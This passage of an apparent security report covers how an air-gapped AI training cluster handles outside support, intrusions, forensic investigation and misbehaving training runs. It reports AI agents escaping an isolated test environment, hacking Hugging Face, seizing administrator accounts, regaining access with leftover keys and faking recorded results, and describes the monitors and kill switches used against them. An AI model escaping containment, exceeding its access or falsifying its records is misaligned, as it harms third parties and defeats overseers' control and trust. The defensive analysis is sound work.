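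Log files need careful review because people send them to vendors out of habit. Support staff at Okta, which sells login services, routinely ask customers to upload recordings of browser activity, which can contain session tokens that let anyone holding them impersonate a logged-in user (Okta, 2023). *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an intruder in the support system had access to files belonging to 134 customers between 28 September and 17 October 2023, and that some of the files held usable tokens. A cluster's logs would face the same risk for as long as the manufacturer kept them. Sending 40 lines instead of the whole file limits the damage, as does a contract that requires the manufacturer to delete them when the case closes.

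### Why a crash dump may contain weights

When a program on an NVIDIA accelerator crashes, the driver can save the accelerator's state to a file for engineers to examine later. *CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025), a guide from the developers of the vLLM software for running language models, explains that the file includes everything in the accelerator's memory by default. For a large model, that comes to hundreds of gigabytes. The memory holds the model's weights, which the accelerator needs for its calculations.

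One dump rarely contains a whole model, because operators divide a large model among many accelerators. If a company spread the weights evenly over 512 accelerators, each dump would hold 1/512 of the model. But a failed job could write a dump from every accelerator, and the folder of debugging files would then contain the complete model. A manufacturer that collected dumps from different servers over several months could also obtain a large share of it.

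Engineers can tell the driver to leave the memory out of a crash dump. The smaller file still identifies the function that crashed, and even the line of code if the developers built the program with that information. In one case the ordinary error message had pointed to communication code, but the dump traced the fault to a function that encodes the positions of words. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows that engineers can also trigger a reduced dump by hand when a job hangs without crashing. The operator has to choose these settings beforehand, since NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* lists the older "lightweight" option as off by default.

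Hardware errors, such as a failed link between accelerators, do not trigger a full dump at all, and those are often the faults for which a crew most needs the manufacturer. You also advises enabling the feature only once engineers can reproduce the error, because it slows programs down. The crew can then replace the trained weights with random numbers, crash the program again and send out a dump with no model in it. This fails only if the crash depends on the values of the weights.

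Automatically removing secrets from a dump is a poor substitute. In 2023 Microsoft investigated how a hacking group, Storm-0558, had obtained one of its signing keys. Its original explanation, quoted in TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, was that a timing bug had left the key in a crash dump and later checks had missed it. According to Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update*, the dump came from an isolated production network and ended up on a debugging server in the corporate network, which a compromised engineer's account could reach. Microsoft added to its explanation in March 2024, and this route is best treated as unconfirmed, but it is still a plausible way for a secret to leave an isolated network, and every step in it was an ordinary part of debugging.

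### Reaching a telephone

Experts usually give advice by telephone, but the SL5 draft bans wireless devices in Red Zones, which rules out mobile phones there. Thiergart and colleagues do not mention wired telephones, but every handset contains a microphone, so their ban on microphones, read strictly, covers wired telephones too.

The simplest solution is a relay, in which one crew member acts as messenger. She writes down the readings, leaves through the vestibule and calls the expert from a room outside the Red Zone. That room must not have a network path to protected information, so she has to carry the notes by hand. Work inside can continue only if two colleagues stay. The walk gives a second person time to check what is leaving, but the messenger may misunderstand the fault or the advice.

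A one-way loudspeaker could save half the walking, because the person at the telephone could speak to the crew without going back in. ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs v15*, which sets out the US government construction rules on which the draft's Red Zones are based, allows some systems that carry sound into a secure room if they have an amplifier. This is presumably because a loudspeaker can work as a crude microphone, and an amplifier stops sound from travelling back along the wire.

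The same rules allow approved wired telephones inside secure rooms. ODNI requires protection against listening through a telephone that is hung up, requires separation from classified systems, and normally prohibits speakerphones. Equipment that doesn't meet these requirements may go only in areas where nobody discusses secrets. A standard from TSG, the US government's telephone security group, accepts a telephone if making it pick up sound while hung up would require altering its insides, and if inspectors can easily check it. Suitable models are on sale, such as the one described in the data sheet *Cisco 8865 TSG Approved Fiber-Enabled Voice and Video Phone*. The draft makes a company's chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority for its Red Zones, so one of them could probably approve an exception.

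The telephone's network socket may be more dangerous than its microphone. That data sheet lists versions with network connections of 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second. If someone connected a server to a gigabit socket, and nothing further along limited the rate, they could copy out a trillion-byte model in a little over two hours. At 64 kilobits per second, the rate of an ordinary digital call, it would take about four years. An operator that installs a telephone should therefore limit the line's data rate in hardware, as it does for the enclave.

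The third option is to bring the expert inside under the escort rule described earlier. She can look at whatever she likes and notice things the crew never thought to mention. However, the visit takes hours to arrange, and she will remember what she saw after she leaves.

### A switch fault in five rounds

Suppose a training job stalls every few hours, and the crew traces the trouble to a switch that serves 32 servers. They replace the switch, but the stalls return, so they suspect the firmware and contact the manufacturer.

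1. The crew describes the stalls and gives the model and firmware version. The expert asks for the error counters on every port.
2. Only ports 17 to 32 are dropping data. Those ports share a block of memory, so she asks how full it is.
3. It is nearly full, although traffic is light. She asks for the log from the ten minutes before it filled up.
4. The log shows several links restarting. She suspects that the firmware never frees the memory that a restarted link was using, and asks the crew to restart an idle link and read the level again.
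5. The level rises, and rises by the same amount on a second try. She recommends going back to the previous firmware until a corrected version can come in through staging and signing.

The expert could not have asked for the log in round three without the reading from round two, so the expert and the crew have to go back and forth. The time this takes depends on the channel. These estimates assume that each round would take 5 minutes with a live login. Working by telephone adds 5 minutes a round for reading instructions back and 5 for checking what the crew may release, and the log extract in round three needs 25 minutes of extra review. A relay adds another 10 minutes of walking per round. A visiting engineer needs six and a half hours to travel and be admitted to the site, after which her escort's checks add 2 minutes a round.

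| Channel | Delay added per round | One-off delay | Total for five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live login | None | None | 25 minutes |
| Wired telephone in the Red Zone | 10 minutes | 25 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Relay to an outside room | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Escorted visit | 2 minutes | 6 hours 30 minutes | 7 hours 5 minutes |

The telephone saves 50 minutes over the relay. At the earlier figure of $200,000 for each hour that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs stands idle, this saves about $167,000, so a company with a cluster of that size has good reason to decide before construction whether to allow telephones. A visit is faster than the relay only if the fault takes at least 21 rounds. Since nobody knows at the start how many rounds a fault will take, the manufacturer's engineer should set out early and turn back if the fault is fixed by telephone first.

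The expert can also reduce the number of rounds by asking for more data in each one. If she had requested the counters, the memory level and the log together, the case would have taken three rounds and saved 50 minutes over the relay, though she would have spent some of that time reviewing data she turned out not to need.

### When the caller is an impostor

An outbound diode stops anyone outside from sending commands over the network. But if someone inside types commands that a caller dictates, that person becomes a return path, and an attacker who can imitate the manufacturer's expert can get commands entered without defeating the diode.

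In the switch case, an attacker might call an hour later, claim to be the expert's colleague and recommend an even older version of the firmware with a security hole he knows how to exploit. The manufacturer signed that version, so it would pass a signature check. The Weight Enclave's ban on unsigned code would stop him from dictating a malicious script, but it would not protect against a harmful choice among approved options.

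The closest real precedent is Microsoft's use of "digital escorts" on US Defense Department cloud systems, uncovered by the American news organisation ProPublica. Engineers abroad, including in China, could not access the systems directly, so they sent their commands to Americans with security clearances, who pasted them in. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month with engineers in China. A job advertisement for escorts offered pay from $18 an hour and listed technical skills as desirable but not essential. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said the escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

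Microsoft told ProPublica that escorts received specific training and that an internal review checked requests. A former vice-president who helped develop the scheme called the remaining risk minimal, partly because logs recorded the activity. Logs offer some protection when a system's owner can repair the damage afterwards, but they cannot recover stolen weights. One escort expected a harmful update to be caught eventually, but did not know whether that would happen before it did damage. The case shows that people will run commands they do not understand, but ProPublica did not establish that any engineer had carried out an attack, and gave no rate of errors or missed warnings.

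The Pentagon changed its rules in September 2025. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and logs must identify the escort and the person escorted and record the commands and changed settings, ProPublica reported. ODNI requires "technically knowledgeable" escorts for maintenance staff in secure rooms. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues sets no technical qualification for escorts, and the next version should add one.

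An isolated site needs several checks, because each of them misses something.

In a call-back, the crew hangs up on any incoming call, rings the manufacturer on a number printed in the contract, and asks for a named engineer and the case number. A familiar voice is weak evidence of identity, since software can imitate one. Call-back stops a stranger posing as the manufacturer, but not an attacker who works there or controls its telephone system.

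*Read-back.* The typist enters a command without running it and reads it aloud, and the expert confirms it. If the expert can see the screen, she can check the line herself. To illustrate the benefit with invented rates, suppose the typist gets 1% of dictated commands wrong and read-back catches nine errors in ten. Over 30 commands, read-back cuts the chance of at least one uncaught error from 26% to 3%. It catches only mistakes, so it doesn't protect against an impostor, who will confirm that the crew has typed his harmful command correctly.

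In *second-person review*, a colleague who knows the equipment explains what the command will do before anyone runs it. If neither person can explain it, they do not run it. For firmware, the reviewer also looks up the security notices for that version, which would expose the impostor in the switch case. This is the most valuable check against deception, but it depends on having the right specialist on shift.

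*Rehearsal on a replica.* Before running any command that changes something, the crew tries it on a spare switch. Rehearsing the link restart and the return to older firmware would take half an hour each, lengthening the relay from two and a half hours to three and a half. Rehearsal reveals a command that crashes the switch, but probably not one that quietly opens a backdoor.

A tired crew will be tempted to skip all four checks when the cluster is down, which is also when a competent attacker will call. Managers can measure how well the checks work by placing fake support calls during drills and counting the harmful instructions the crew carries out.

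## Intrusions: containment, evidence and outside investigators

A cluster with no outside connection can still be compromised. A caller can talk the crew into typing a harmful command, or an employee can do the damage directly. Anything that enters the site can also carry an attack, such as a server with altered firmware, a signed update from a supplier that an intruder controls, a technician's USB drive or a document in the training data. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an opponent with the resources of 1,000 specialists, years of time and up to $1 billion for one operation. They warn that such an opponent could combine attacks on software with attacks on training data to increase the harm. An operator facing this kind of opponent should expect isolation to fail at some point and prepare for it.

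### An intruder who cannot call home

In an ordinary intrusion, the malicious software contacts a server that the attacker controls and receives commands from it. An air gap prevents this, so the software has to follow instructions written in advance, as Stuxnet did when it damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Otherwise, the attacker needs an insider, or drives that carry commands in and stolen data out.

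The lack of two-way remote access gives defenders more time, because an attacker who cannot see the cluster does not know that anyone has noticed him. It also removes a warning sign, since security software often catches intruders by detecting their connections to outside servers. Prewritten sabotage can still start on a set date, or when someone unplugs the infected machine.

AI may give the intruder live control again. In its technical report on an attack that its own AI agents carried out in July 2026, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. An isolated training cluster runs capable models on its own hardware, so a compromised or misaligned model could direct an attack without any link to the outside.

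Defenders lose the security services that run in a vendor's cloud, online databases of known malware, and specialists who normally connect remotely. They also lose commercial AI models, although these may be less useful in an intrusion than they seem. The victim of the July attack was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The models were Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. Analysing more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days.

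The company now recommends having such a model vetted and ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. An isolated operator has to follow this advice anyway, and it already owns the accelerators to run the model.

### A management server under suspicion

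In April 2025, Revision 3 of NIST's incident response guide, Special Publication 800-61, replaced an older four-phase cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. The guide lists the results to achieve, such as an estimate of the incident's size, and leaves most of the procedure to each organisation. The invented case below shows what the procedure might look like in a Weight Enclave.

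An alert might show that a management server has logged in to 40 storage servers within a minute, although nobody had scheduled maintenance. This is serious because management servers have broad control over a cluster. In Guo and Tomlinson's reference design, the management zone configures the computing servers, storage and networks, manages identities, and handles auditing and monitoring. An intruder there could create an account and then delete the record of its creation.

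The crew therefore can't trust the server's own logs. They compare these logs with the copy sent through a data diode to a separate recorder, and find eleven entries missing from the server. They also check the server's programs against the enclave's list of approved software and find one that is not on it. The *detection* stage has taken two hours and needed no outside help.

*Scoping* means finding out which machines and accounts the intruder has reached, and since when. A signed tool searches every server for the program's fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and finds it on two more machines, one of which stores checkpoints. The first suspicious login was nine days ago, an hour after two technicians installed an update to the monitoring software. The update is the intruder's most likely way in, but the technicians are possible suspects too.

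The supplier may know whether other customers have found the same program. The crew can ask by sending out the program's fingerprint, which is only 64 characters long. But if the intruder is inside the supplier's network, asking will alert him, so headquarters may want to consult a government agency first.

To contain the intrusion, the crew disconnects the three machines from the network but leaves them switched on, because cutting the power would erase their memory. They also stop all drives from leaving the site and close the enclave's outbound link. Training can continue for a while without the management server, but nobody can bring in spare servers until a clean replacement takes over. The replacement needs a system image more than nine days old. If the crew suspects that the training code itself has changed, they should halt the run.

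Containment can involve far more than three machines. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI shut down six workloads its agents had created, disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had set up. A crew of four could not do that quickly by hand, so the enclave's menu of signed tools should include commands for disabling accounts and isolating servers in bulk.

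*Evidence capture* starts with memory, which is lost first, and continues with disks and firmware. At 2 gigabytes per second, copying 512 gigabytes of memory takes about four minutes, and copying an 8-terabyte disk takes just over an hour. Sending that disk copy through the 250-kilobit link estimated earlier would take eight years, so it has to stay inside or be carried out by hand. The crew records who handles each copy and also calculates the copy's fingerprint. Sending the fingerprints to headquarters through the communicator the same day makes it possible to prove later that nobody on site has altered the copies.

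*Eradication* means reinstalling the affected machines, checking or replacing their firmware, and replacing every credential they held. It can easily fail, as OpenAI found. On 5 July its responders took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and brought a rebuilt version online the next day. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running on another model regained administrator access with keys that the earlier activity had left in readable storage. A crew should therefore treat every key on a compromised server as stolen and search the rest of the cluster for copies.

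The expensive decision in *recovery* is which checkpoint to trust. Going back nine days on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would waste about $43 million at the earlier figure of $200,000 an hour. If the recorder received the fingerprint of each checkpoint when the software saved it, the crew can quickly tell whether anyone has changed the file since. But they cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the training code was already corrupt when it produced the checkpoint.

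The crew could test for that by rerunning samples of the nine days of training with clean code and comparing the results. Rerunning 5% would take about eleven hours and cost $2.2 million. The method works only if training gives the same result each time, and it can miss tampering in steps that nobody reruns. It is still a reasonable first test before discarding $43 million of work.

| Stage | What local staff need | What has to leave | What has to enter |
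|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Independent copy of the logs, list of approved programs | Nothing | Nothing, if warning signs of known attacks are already inside |
| Scoping | Signed search tool, record of every delivery and change | The program's fingerprint | The supplier's or agency's answer |
| Containment | Authority to disconnect machines, a clean spare server | A warning to headquarters and other sites | Nothing |
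| Evidence capture | Copying tools, blank encrypted drives, a locked store | Fingerprints of the copies | A forensic specialist, if the crew has none |
| Eradication | Old system images, spare parts, new keys | Nothing | A corrected update |
| Recovery | Fingerprints of checkpoints, clean training code | A summary of findings | Headquarters' decision on discarding progress |

### Evidence that contains weights

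One of the three infected machines stores checkpoints, so a copy of its disk contains the model. Forensic firms often work on disk copies in their own laboratories, but they cannot do so here. Removing the checkpoints first would not make the copy safe, because an intruder who was collecting weights would have hidden them in other files. Even the malicious program could contain a hidden encryption key, so the crew should send its fingerprint and a description of its behaviour before considering whether to send the file itself.

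The investigator therefore has to come to the evidence. If she arrives without clearance and with unapproved tools, she will spend the first day or more waiting. An operator should clear a few people at two forensic firms in advance, as it might for its main suppliers. With two firms, the operator has an alternative if one also works for the supplier under suspicion. Staff can test and sign the investigators' tools beforehand and keep them on a workstation that never leaves the Red Zone. The investigator then leaves with reviewed notes but no copies of the evidence.

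This arrangement gives the company control of the evidence against itself, which a regulator or court may not accept. The company could keep the original copies on site in a safe with two locks and give the forensic firm one of the combinations. It could not then open the safe alone, and the fingerprints already held outside would reveal a substituted copy.

Companies are beginning to accept standing access for outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with the AI evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The firms can see model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on their needs. The agreements are a useful precedent for clearing investigators before an incident, although these firms assess safety and investigating break-ins requires different skills.

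### When the suspect works on site

In the invented case, the malicious program could have come from the supplier or from someone on the crew. If nine of the site's 24 staff had administrator access to the management server during those nine days, suspending all nine would leave 15 people. At the earlier rate of six people per post, they could fill two posts around the clock, so the site could maintain two-person integrity but could not cover four specialisms. It would have to borrow cleared staff from another site.

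A less drastic option is to keep the nine at work without administrator rights and never pair them with one another. This requires planning the pairs, because a randomly chosen pair from that crew would be two suspects 13% of the time. The people who copy the evidence and escort the investigator should come from the other 15.

Somebody at another site should lead the inquiry, starting with the recorder's copy of the logs, which the suspects cannot edit. If she can read it without telling the staff on shift, she may be able to narrow the list of suspects before anyone knows there is one. Waiting is also risky, since an insider can do in person much of what the air gap prevents an outside attacker from doing. He could carry a drive out of the building, or stage an emergency to get a connection opened. A good rule would be to suspend a suspect at once if he can still reach weights, keys or the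 evidence, and otherwise to watch him for a short, fixed period.

An employee who suspects a colleague also needs a way to report the suspicion without going through the shift leader, who may be involved. A direct line to the security office from a room outside the Red Zone would be enough.

### Threat intelligence that carries an attack

Investigators rely on threat intelligence, meaning information about attacks seen elsewhere. It must enter the cluster quickly to be useful, and a capable opponent could tamper with it on the way.

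The safest form is a list of fingerprints of known malicious files. Each entry has exactly 64 characters, all digits or the letters a to f, so a simple program can reject anything else. A list of 10,000 takes less than a megabyte. An attacker could still add the fingerprint of a legitimate system file, which would make the site's own defences remove that file from every server. The crew should compare each new list with its inventory of approved software and have a person investigate any match.

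Detection rules are more useful than fingerprints because they can recognise new variants of an attack, but they are also more dangerous. A rule can do serious damage even without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's faulty detection-rule update did in July 2024. New rules should run on a few spare servers first.

Written reports can arrive as plain text, which removes anything hidden in the file format. Like log lines, they can still contain hostile instructions, so an AI agent that reads them should be unable to act. Dutta's *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* describes an OPSWAT product that scans and cleans files, including malware samples, before passing them through a diode. Scanning helps, but it works best against known attacks. A malware sample is better left outside, where a specialist can study it and send in only the resulting fingerprint or rule.

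### The July 2026 investigation at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test case for outside investigation at an AI company. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment it had meant to isolate. Agents escaped and compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their evidence.

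OpenAI hired outside specialists, including CrowdStrike, to check its key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study why the agents behaved as they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their report on 26 August. It ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

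The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked staff for data. OpenAI at first shared about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the gaps in a draft, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the new set included the agents that had written them. They concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

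Roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, they found, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Several other points remained open:

- *Whether the records were complete and genuine.* Agents had faked some of the recorded results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, and by the day before, agents had administrator rights that could have let them alter those messages.
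- *Whether the analysis was right.* Many transcripts ran to millions of words, so AI agents did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues could not exclude that it had misled them.
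- *How the main model would behave if questioned.* OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the investigators could not run it.
- *Why training had produced this behaviour.* This was outside the agreed scope, as were the extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

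In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". More time and a wider scope would have removed some of them, but no amount of time would restore a record that an agent had successfully altered. METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

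### The same inquiry behind a one-way boundary

Dutta claims that data diodes would have blocked this attack at every stage. That is plausible for the attack on Hugging Face, because it depended on a two-way connection. However, the agents also took control of a cluster inside OpenAI on 19 July, and a diode at the outer boundary would not have prevented that. An isolated site would have to investigate this kind of internal takeover without an outside victim to compare evidence with. It would also lack outside logs like those Hugging Face's investigators used. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs.

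With an outbound-only boundary, OpenAI could have continuously copied the agents' messages and transcripts to a recorder outside. The investigators could have started work in their own office, with messages that the agents could not have edited after they were copied. This would have answered one of their main doubts, but the copy would still have included any results that an agent had faked beforehand. The investigators would still have had to ask staff inside for anything missing from the copy. A company that is protecting weights is also unlikely to allow an outbound link with enough capacity for all this data.

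An inbound-only boundary or an air gap would have required the investigators to work on site. They already did so and relied on staff for data, so their method would have changed little. Their first visit began the same evening they reached an agreement with OpenAI, but at an SL5 site that would have been impossible unless they were already cleared or had escorts. Three investigators on site for six days would have needed up to 18 escort-days from SenL-5 staff. They also could not have taken transcripts home between visits, and any question that occurred to them at home would have had to wait until the next visit.

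They would also need an AI model inside the boundary. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens (fragments of words) per minute, ten times the original limit. An isolated training cluster could supply that capacity by diverting some of its accelerators. The model should come from a different developer than the one under investigation, and staff should import and approve it in advance. The suspect model should also remain available in a sealed test environment so investigators can question it.

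The text of the finished 91-page report is perhaps 300 kilobytes, which would take about ten seconds to send out at 250 kilobits per second, although reviewing it for secrets could take days. In total, the inquiry might have taken a week or two longer with escorts, or perhaps only a few days with a cleared team. These are guesses, but they suggest that an outside investigation can work without remote access if the operator has prepared for one.

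### Shared playbooks and reporting deadlines

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society which security projects deserve the most effort. Common frameworks and playbooks for responding to AI security incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

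Several contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations could expand Irregular's market, including testing standards, which ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The disclosure does not list playbooks or incident sharing, so there is less reason to discount their rankings.

Both proposals are sound, but an isolated site would need its own version of each. A playbook that begins with calling a response firm and giving it remote access won't work there. The site's version should specify who copies the evidence, which investigators have clearance and how to send a warning out. A sharing system should offer its warnings as fixed-format lists that a site can import through a one-way link, and should accept reports from members that can't log in to it. Isolated sites have more to gain from shared playbooks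 than the importance ranking suggests, because their crews must handle the first hours of an incident alone.

Frontier developers also have legal duties to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to filing an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. If the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, they have two days. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that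 it matters to investors.

The thresholds differ as much as the deadlines. As enacted, California's law counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that causes neither might not qualify on that ground. Regulators may still be interested in incidents that a company considered minor. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Operators should therefore also record why they decided not to report an incident.

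An isolated site can meet all these deadlines for a first report, which needs only a page or two of text. The communicator can send it from an office outside the Red Zone. Finding the cause will often take longer, as it does at connected companies. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the 19 July alert, but its technical report took 38 days.

The crew may be able to determine whether the weights were stolen, the most urgent question, sooner than a connected company could. In the invented case, the intruder had nine days and the network was capped at 250 kilobits per second, so at most 24 gigabytes could have left the enclave over the network, or 2.4% of a trillion-byte model. The crew can calculate that limit within minutes, but it holds only if the cap is in hardware that the intruder could not change. They then have to account for every drive that left the building and assume that the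 intruder has any encryption key within their reach.

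## Stopping a misbehaving training run

A training run can go wrong without an intruder. The model may stop learning, in which case each further hour of computing is probably wasted. It may also act outside its permitted scope, for example by trying to reach the internet from a cluster that is supposed to have no internet access. An operator has time to calculate the cost of wasted computing before deciding whether to stop the run, but a model that exceeds its scope can do irreversible harm within minutes.

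| | Run that stops learning | Model that exceeds its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Typical signals | Prediction errors jump or keep rising, test scores fall behind | Requests to forbidden addresses, use of passwords nobody supplied, attempts to switch off monitoring |
| Harm from delay | Wasted computing, which grows steadily | Possible damage to other systems at any moment |
| First act | Protect the last good checkpoint, then roll back if the run does not recover | Pause the model's output and its use of tools |
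| Cutting the power | Almost never useful | Necessary if the crew cannot trust the software that stops the job |

### A run that stops learning

The main signal is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. It normally falls slowly. In a loss spike it jumps and often recovers by itself, while in a divergence it stays high or keeps climbing. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the correction computed at each training step, may rise at the same time. Corrupted data can be harder to spot because the loss may even fall, for instance when a damaged file repeats the same text.

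According to older training logs, researchers intervened often. Meta's engineers published a logbook for OPT-175B, a language model they trained on 992 GPUs over about two months and released in 2022. When the loss diverged, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which scales the correction at each step. They also tightened the limit on gradients and briefly tried a different training algorithm. Google's *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 loss spikes in the training of its largest model. The team restarted from roughly 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The loss did not spike when they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, so bad data alone did not cause the spikes.

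Developers of more recent models report more stable runs. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes for Kimi K2 in 2025, though both companies were describing their own successful runs. Open projects have reported more trouble. Marin, a project led from Stanford University that trains models in public, had repeated loss spikes in a 32-billion-parameter run in 2025 and eventually changed the model's architecture partway through. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a small model that had processed about a trillion tokens before test scores showed it lagging behind an even smaller predecessor. The team found a bug in the way its software set random numbers across GPUs and restarted training from the beginning.

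Researchers also change runs that are going well. Planned code changes restarted the two large ByteDance jobs mentioned earlier once every two or three days on average. In a Weight Enclave, each of those changes would need testing and a signature. A learning rate is only a number, however, so the operator could approve a range in advance and let researchers adjust it without signing new code. Researchers could watch the loss from an office on the SL5 Network, since a few numbers per step fit easily under the bandwidth cap.

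The cost of a slow decision is

wasted compute = accelerators × hours until a decision × cost per accelerator-hour.

The table uses the earlier assumption of $2 per hour.

| Time until a decision | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (automatic rule) | $3,300 | $33,000 |
| 2.5 hours | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 hours (overnight) | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 64 hours (weekend) | $1.28 million | $12.8 million |

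Pausing a run while people deliberate saves little money, because idle accelerators cost almost as much as busy ones. Suppose that three spikes in ten need a rollback and that a researcher takes two hours to decide. On 100,000 accelerators, pausing wastes $400,000 every time, while continuing wastes that much only if the run needs a rollback, or $120,000 on average. The crew should therefore let the run continue and make sure that no program deletes the last good checkpoint. A pause makes sense only if they can use the accelerators for something else, such as tests to find the cause.

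A rollback like Google's would take about 43 minutes, with 33 spent repeating 100 steps at 20 seconds each and about ten spent restarting. On 100,000 accelerators, this would cost about $144,000, well within the limit suggested earlier for a shift leader. At night, software could roll back the run automatically if the loss stayed high for half an hour. It should do so at most twice before waiting for a researcher, because a third spike suggests a cause that skipping data will not fix, such as a defective chip.

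### A model that exceeds its scope

The risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model practises tasks, often with tools such as a command line, and earns rewards for good results. Detecting misbehaviour at this stage takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use in suspicious cases, and investigative agents can read the full transcript, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

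OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored. If half of a 100,000-GPU cluster were generating model output, the monitors would need the equivalent of another 10,000 GPUs, which would cost $20,000 an hour. An isolated operator has to run all the monitors inside the boundary, because the outbound link is too slow to send the transcripts elsewhere.

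Early detection can help far more than that. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack on Hugging Face through the expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test probably overstates how well the monitors would have performed, since their designers already knew about the attack, but it still suggests responders could have had more than a day to prevent the breach.

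Operators should first block the model's output and disconnect its tools, leaving the machines on for investigators. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can wait, because it undoes the later training but not the model's effects on other systems. Cutting the power should be the last resort, because it destroys evidence and unsaved work.

The crew would need that last resort if agents gained administrator rights over the software meant to stop them. In September 2025, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches built into AI hardware. He complained that today's safety work "assumes that you can pull the plug", according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues share the concern, and ranked threat models of AI systems attacking their own infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness. An isolated site should have a power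 switch that works without the cluster's network and that no program on the cluster can disable.

### OpenAI's stop and pause of September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no live internet access. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post, and it asked the chatbot for help. Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times from OpenAI's report:

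- 9:50: the agent received its first reply from outside.
- 10:02: the monitoring system raised a top-priority alert.
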